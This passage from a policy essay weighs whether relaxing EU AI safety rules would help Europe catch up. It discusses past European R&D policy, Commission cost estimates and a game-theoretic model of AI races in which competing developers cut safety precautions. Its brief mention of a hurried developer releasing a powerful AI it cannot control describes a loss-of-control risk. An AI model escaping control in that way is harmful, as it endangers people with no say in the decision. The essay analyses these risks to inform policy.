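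The exemption's effect is hard to isolate. Alliances between European electronics firms multiplied in the mid-1980s, but ESPRIT and the plans for a single market arrived at the same time, and Bull, ICL and Siemens had opened their joint laboratory before the exemption took effect. The exemption may well have made later agreements cheaper and less risky for lawyers to approve, but European chip and computer makers did not regain their lost market share.

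The risk in relaxing such a rule was that rivals meeting to discuss research would also discuss prices. Tomaso Duso, Lars-Hendrik Röller and Jo Seldeslachts tested this on American firms, which had gained similar protection under a 1984 law. They found signs of collusion where direct competitors belonged to several joint ventures, but ventures between non-competitors seemed to make the firms more efficient. The European cap on market share therefore addressed the right problem. The EU has renewed the exemption several times, most recently in 2023, and few people consider it a mistake.

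Regulation 418/85 is the best precedent for people who want to loosen AI rules, because it removed a real obstacle at modest risk. It was also narrow and kept the prohibitions that mattered most to customers. But it failed as a way of catching up, as did the rest of the policy.

### Would loosening narrow the gap?

Oakley's explanation of Alvey's failure is a good reason to take loosening AI safety rules seriously. If research grants achieve little where firms lack the conditions to turn research into products, governments should improve those conditions, including regulation. Changing a rule also costs taxpayers very little. Telecommunications is an encouraging example. From 1988 the Community forced governments to end the national monopolies' control over telephones and modems, which research money had not done, and most governments opened the whole industry to competition in 1998.

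But those rules protected the monopolies, while most of the AI Act's rules protect the public. A new law can also help firms, as the one that reserved radio frequencies for GSM did. A single European AI law can do the same if it replaces 27 national ones, and companies may benefit more from fewer, clearer rules than from a postponement. This supports removing duplication and writing the standards faster, but gives little support for lowering the level of protection.

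The Commission's own estimates of the benefit are small. According to Niestadt's briefing, it expected the Omnibus to save companies up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. More than half of that, €222.75 million, came from easing the duty to train staff. The postponement would save between €68 million and €204 million. The total adds up only with the higher figure, and with the lower one it would be about €294 million. Even the full amount is less than 0.1% of the extra annual investment that Draghi thinks Europe needs.

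Administrative costs exclude what firms lose when launches are delayed or investors stay away. Those losses could be larger, but the Commission did not estimate them. As with the Chips Act, it carried out no separate impact assessment, this time saying that the amendments were technical.

Many critics of the AI Act also doubt that the Omnibus will do much. *AI Act delay is not enough* (2026), from the technology industry's European association DIGITALEUROPE, called for a quick postponement and then deeper reform. Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks the Act overregulates, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and only give Brussels more time. Deeper changes might help more, but American companies will get the same relief as European ones. The lobby group CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, also asked for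 the delay. If the rules cost everybody less, Europeans may get new products sooner, but European developers won't catch up with their rivals as a result.

It would have been unfair to fine a small company for failing to meet requirements that no usable standard had yet explained, which is a good reason for the delay and has nothing to do with catching up. One standard, on how AI providers manage quality, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in preparation. If they are late again, there will be the same pressure to postpone the new dates.

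### Is the gain worth the added risk?

The postponed duties address bias, unreliable behaviour, weak security and a lack of transparency. Other laws, such as those against discrimination, still apply in the meantime, but a rejected applicant will find it harder to prove a violation without the logs and documentation that the Act requires.

The effects will also outlast the delay. A type of system lawfully on sale before the new deadline stays exempt until its maker significantly changes the design. Only systems meant for public authorities must comply by a fixed date, in August 2030, regardless of design changes. A bank could buy a loan-scoring program in November 2027 and keep using it for years, while a competing program first sold two months later would have to meet every requirement. The exemption gives companies a reason to launch early and avoid significant design changes, even though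 the policy is meant to encourage innovation.

These are harms to individuals, and a society can discover and correct many of them. The most powerful models carry a different kind of risk, which is that a developer in a hurry releases something it cannot control. The fear of falling behind could do the most damage in the race to build these models. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents this year. The European Council, which brings together the heads of the EU's governments, has received an open letter urging it to enforce the rules on such models in full.

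### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is set by chance, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, its AI has an 80 percent chance of working and a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster for everyone.

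A team that wins without causing a disaster gets 1, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. If the winner succeeds, the losers' payoff depends on their "enmity", which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1. Each team's capability is between 0 and 1, and neither knows its own or its rival's. Both start with a safety of 0.8. If one team cuts its safety to 0.79, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.8, so this raises its expected payoff by about 0.008. The cut also adds one percentage point to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The team makes the cut, and its rival does the same for the same reason. Both keep cutting until their safety reaches 0.5, where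 the gain and the loss from another small cut are both 0.005.

The chance of disaster is now 50 percent. Each team's expected value is 0.25, because it wins half the time and half of those wins end in disaster. If both teams had kept to full safety, each would have won just as often and had an expected value of 0.5. Neither team can reach that outcome alone, because a team that stays careful while the other does not will probably lose.

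The table gives the chance of disaster for this case and three variations, from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Case | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Three teams, enmity 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1, capability from 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

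A third competitor makes the race more dangerous here. The race is safer when rivals are friendlier, or when skill counts for more than cutting corners, as in the last row. More surprisingly, it is safest when teams don't know their own strength or their rivals', because a team that knows it is weak or that a rival is close has more reason to take risks.

In the case where everyone knows everything, the second team increases the danger by catching up. The leader wins, and its safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.8, the chance of disaster is 20 percent. If the second team narrows the lead to 0.3, the leader has to cut its precautions to stay in front, and the chance rises to 70 percent. Only the runner-up has this effect, so the result applies more to China and the United States than to Europe.

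The model assumes that there is one prize and one decision, that no government can punish a careless team, and that safety work never makes a product better. Real AI companies sell to customers who may leave after a bad failure. Later models relax some of these assumptions. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises one by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance and a high enough risk rules out endless racing. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to hold a slower pace, whereas secrecy helped in the older model. The difference probably arises because firms that decide repeatedly can respond to what they see a rival do. The later result is more useful for policy, since any agreement to slow down would need a way to check that the other side was complying.

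*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that racing also gives safety researchers less time to study AI systems at each level of capability before developers move on to the next.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment that tested whether people behave as such models predict. Its 338 participants played in pairs and repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of one and paid more immediately, but it raised the risk of a setback if that player won or tied. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent. Players were no more careful at 90 percent than at 60, although the researchers had predicted they would be. Players' attitudes to risk did not predict their choices.

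When the researchers looked for other patterns, they found that the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was only just significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The paper's title therefore overstates the evidence. The reaction to a rival's behaviour is better supported, and it fits the model's account of how two careful competitors become careless.

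### The same argument in Washington, and a British alternative

American officials make a lag argument about China, although Chinese models still trail American ones. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. In November 2026, according to Reuters, President Trump said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. The argument is therefore a forecast, like the one Congress made about Japan in 1983, when American firms led the computer industry. Congress funded Strategic Computing partly because of that forecast.

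The US government's June export order against Anthropic's two newest models suggests that it thought some risks justified a pause, regardless of what it said about the race with China.

Both leading and trailing countries can cite competition as a reason to relax AI safety rules. French ministers say that Europe cannot accept strict rules because America and China are ahead, and American officials say that America cannot accept them because China might catch up. If they all relax their rules, each gives up some safety and their relative positions may hardly change. In the race model, this can happen even when every government describes its own position accurately.

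On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to his office, Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. If all the main competitors adopted the same rule, it would put none of them at a disadvantage, so the second premise of the trade-off argument would no longer apply between them.

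Burnham's plan is weak because it puts international principles before a British AI law, which could delay the law for a long time. The United States opposes international regulation, arguing that it would hold back innovation. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, replied that good regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The EU says it will keep enforcing its own rules while it seeks a wider agreement. It has also backed a proposal by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. Starting with its own rules is the better order if the EU actually enforces them, because it doesn't depend on the United States changing its position.

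### Where the comparison with the 1980s breaks down

The Fifth Generation project is a warning against exaggerating what a rival can do, but it is an imperfect guide to AI. Japan's machines had no customers, whereas the American AI companies have a real lead, with products that people use every day and far more money than their European competitors. The comparison is more useful for questioning predictions, such as the claim that the race will be over in two years and anyone who pauses to test a model will lose for good. Forecasts of runaway AI deserve the scrutiny that officials failed to give Japan's ten-year plan, though they could be right, since AI can help to improve AI.

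The consequences of being wrong are different too. When an ESPRIT project failed, taxpayers and participants lost money, and they could stop paying. If a government loosens a safety rule and a dangerous system causes harm, the victims may be people who had no part in the decision, possibly in another country, and some kinds of damage cannot be undone. The European programmes provide no such case because nobody asked for weaker safety rules in order to build better chips.

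Aviation offers one case of weak safety oversight during a race to catch up. In 2011 Boeing rushed to launch the 737 MAX in response to a more efficient Airbus, and the American regulator had delegated much of the safety certification to Boeing's own staff. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. A congressional investigation blamed the pressure to compete with Airbus and the regulator's weak oversight, among other causes. The aircraft was grounded worldwide for well over a year, which cost Boeing more than $20 billion and let Airbus pull further ahead. One disaster cannot establish a general rule, and many hurried products do no harm. But adequate precautions would have cost Boeing little by comparison, so they would have been worthwhile even if it cared only about catching up.
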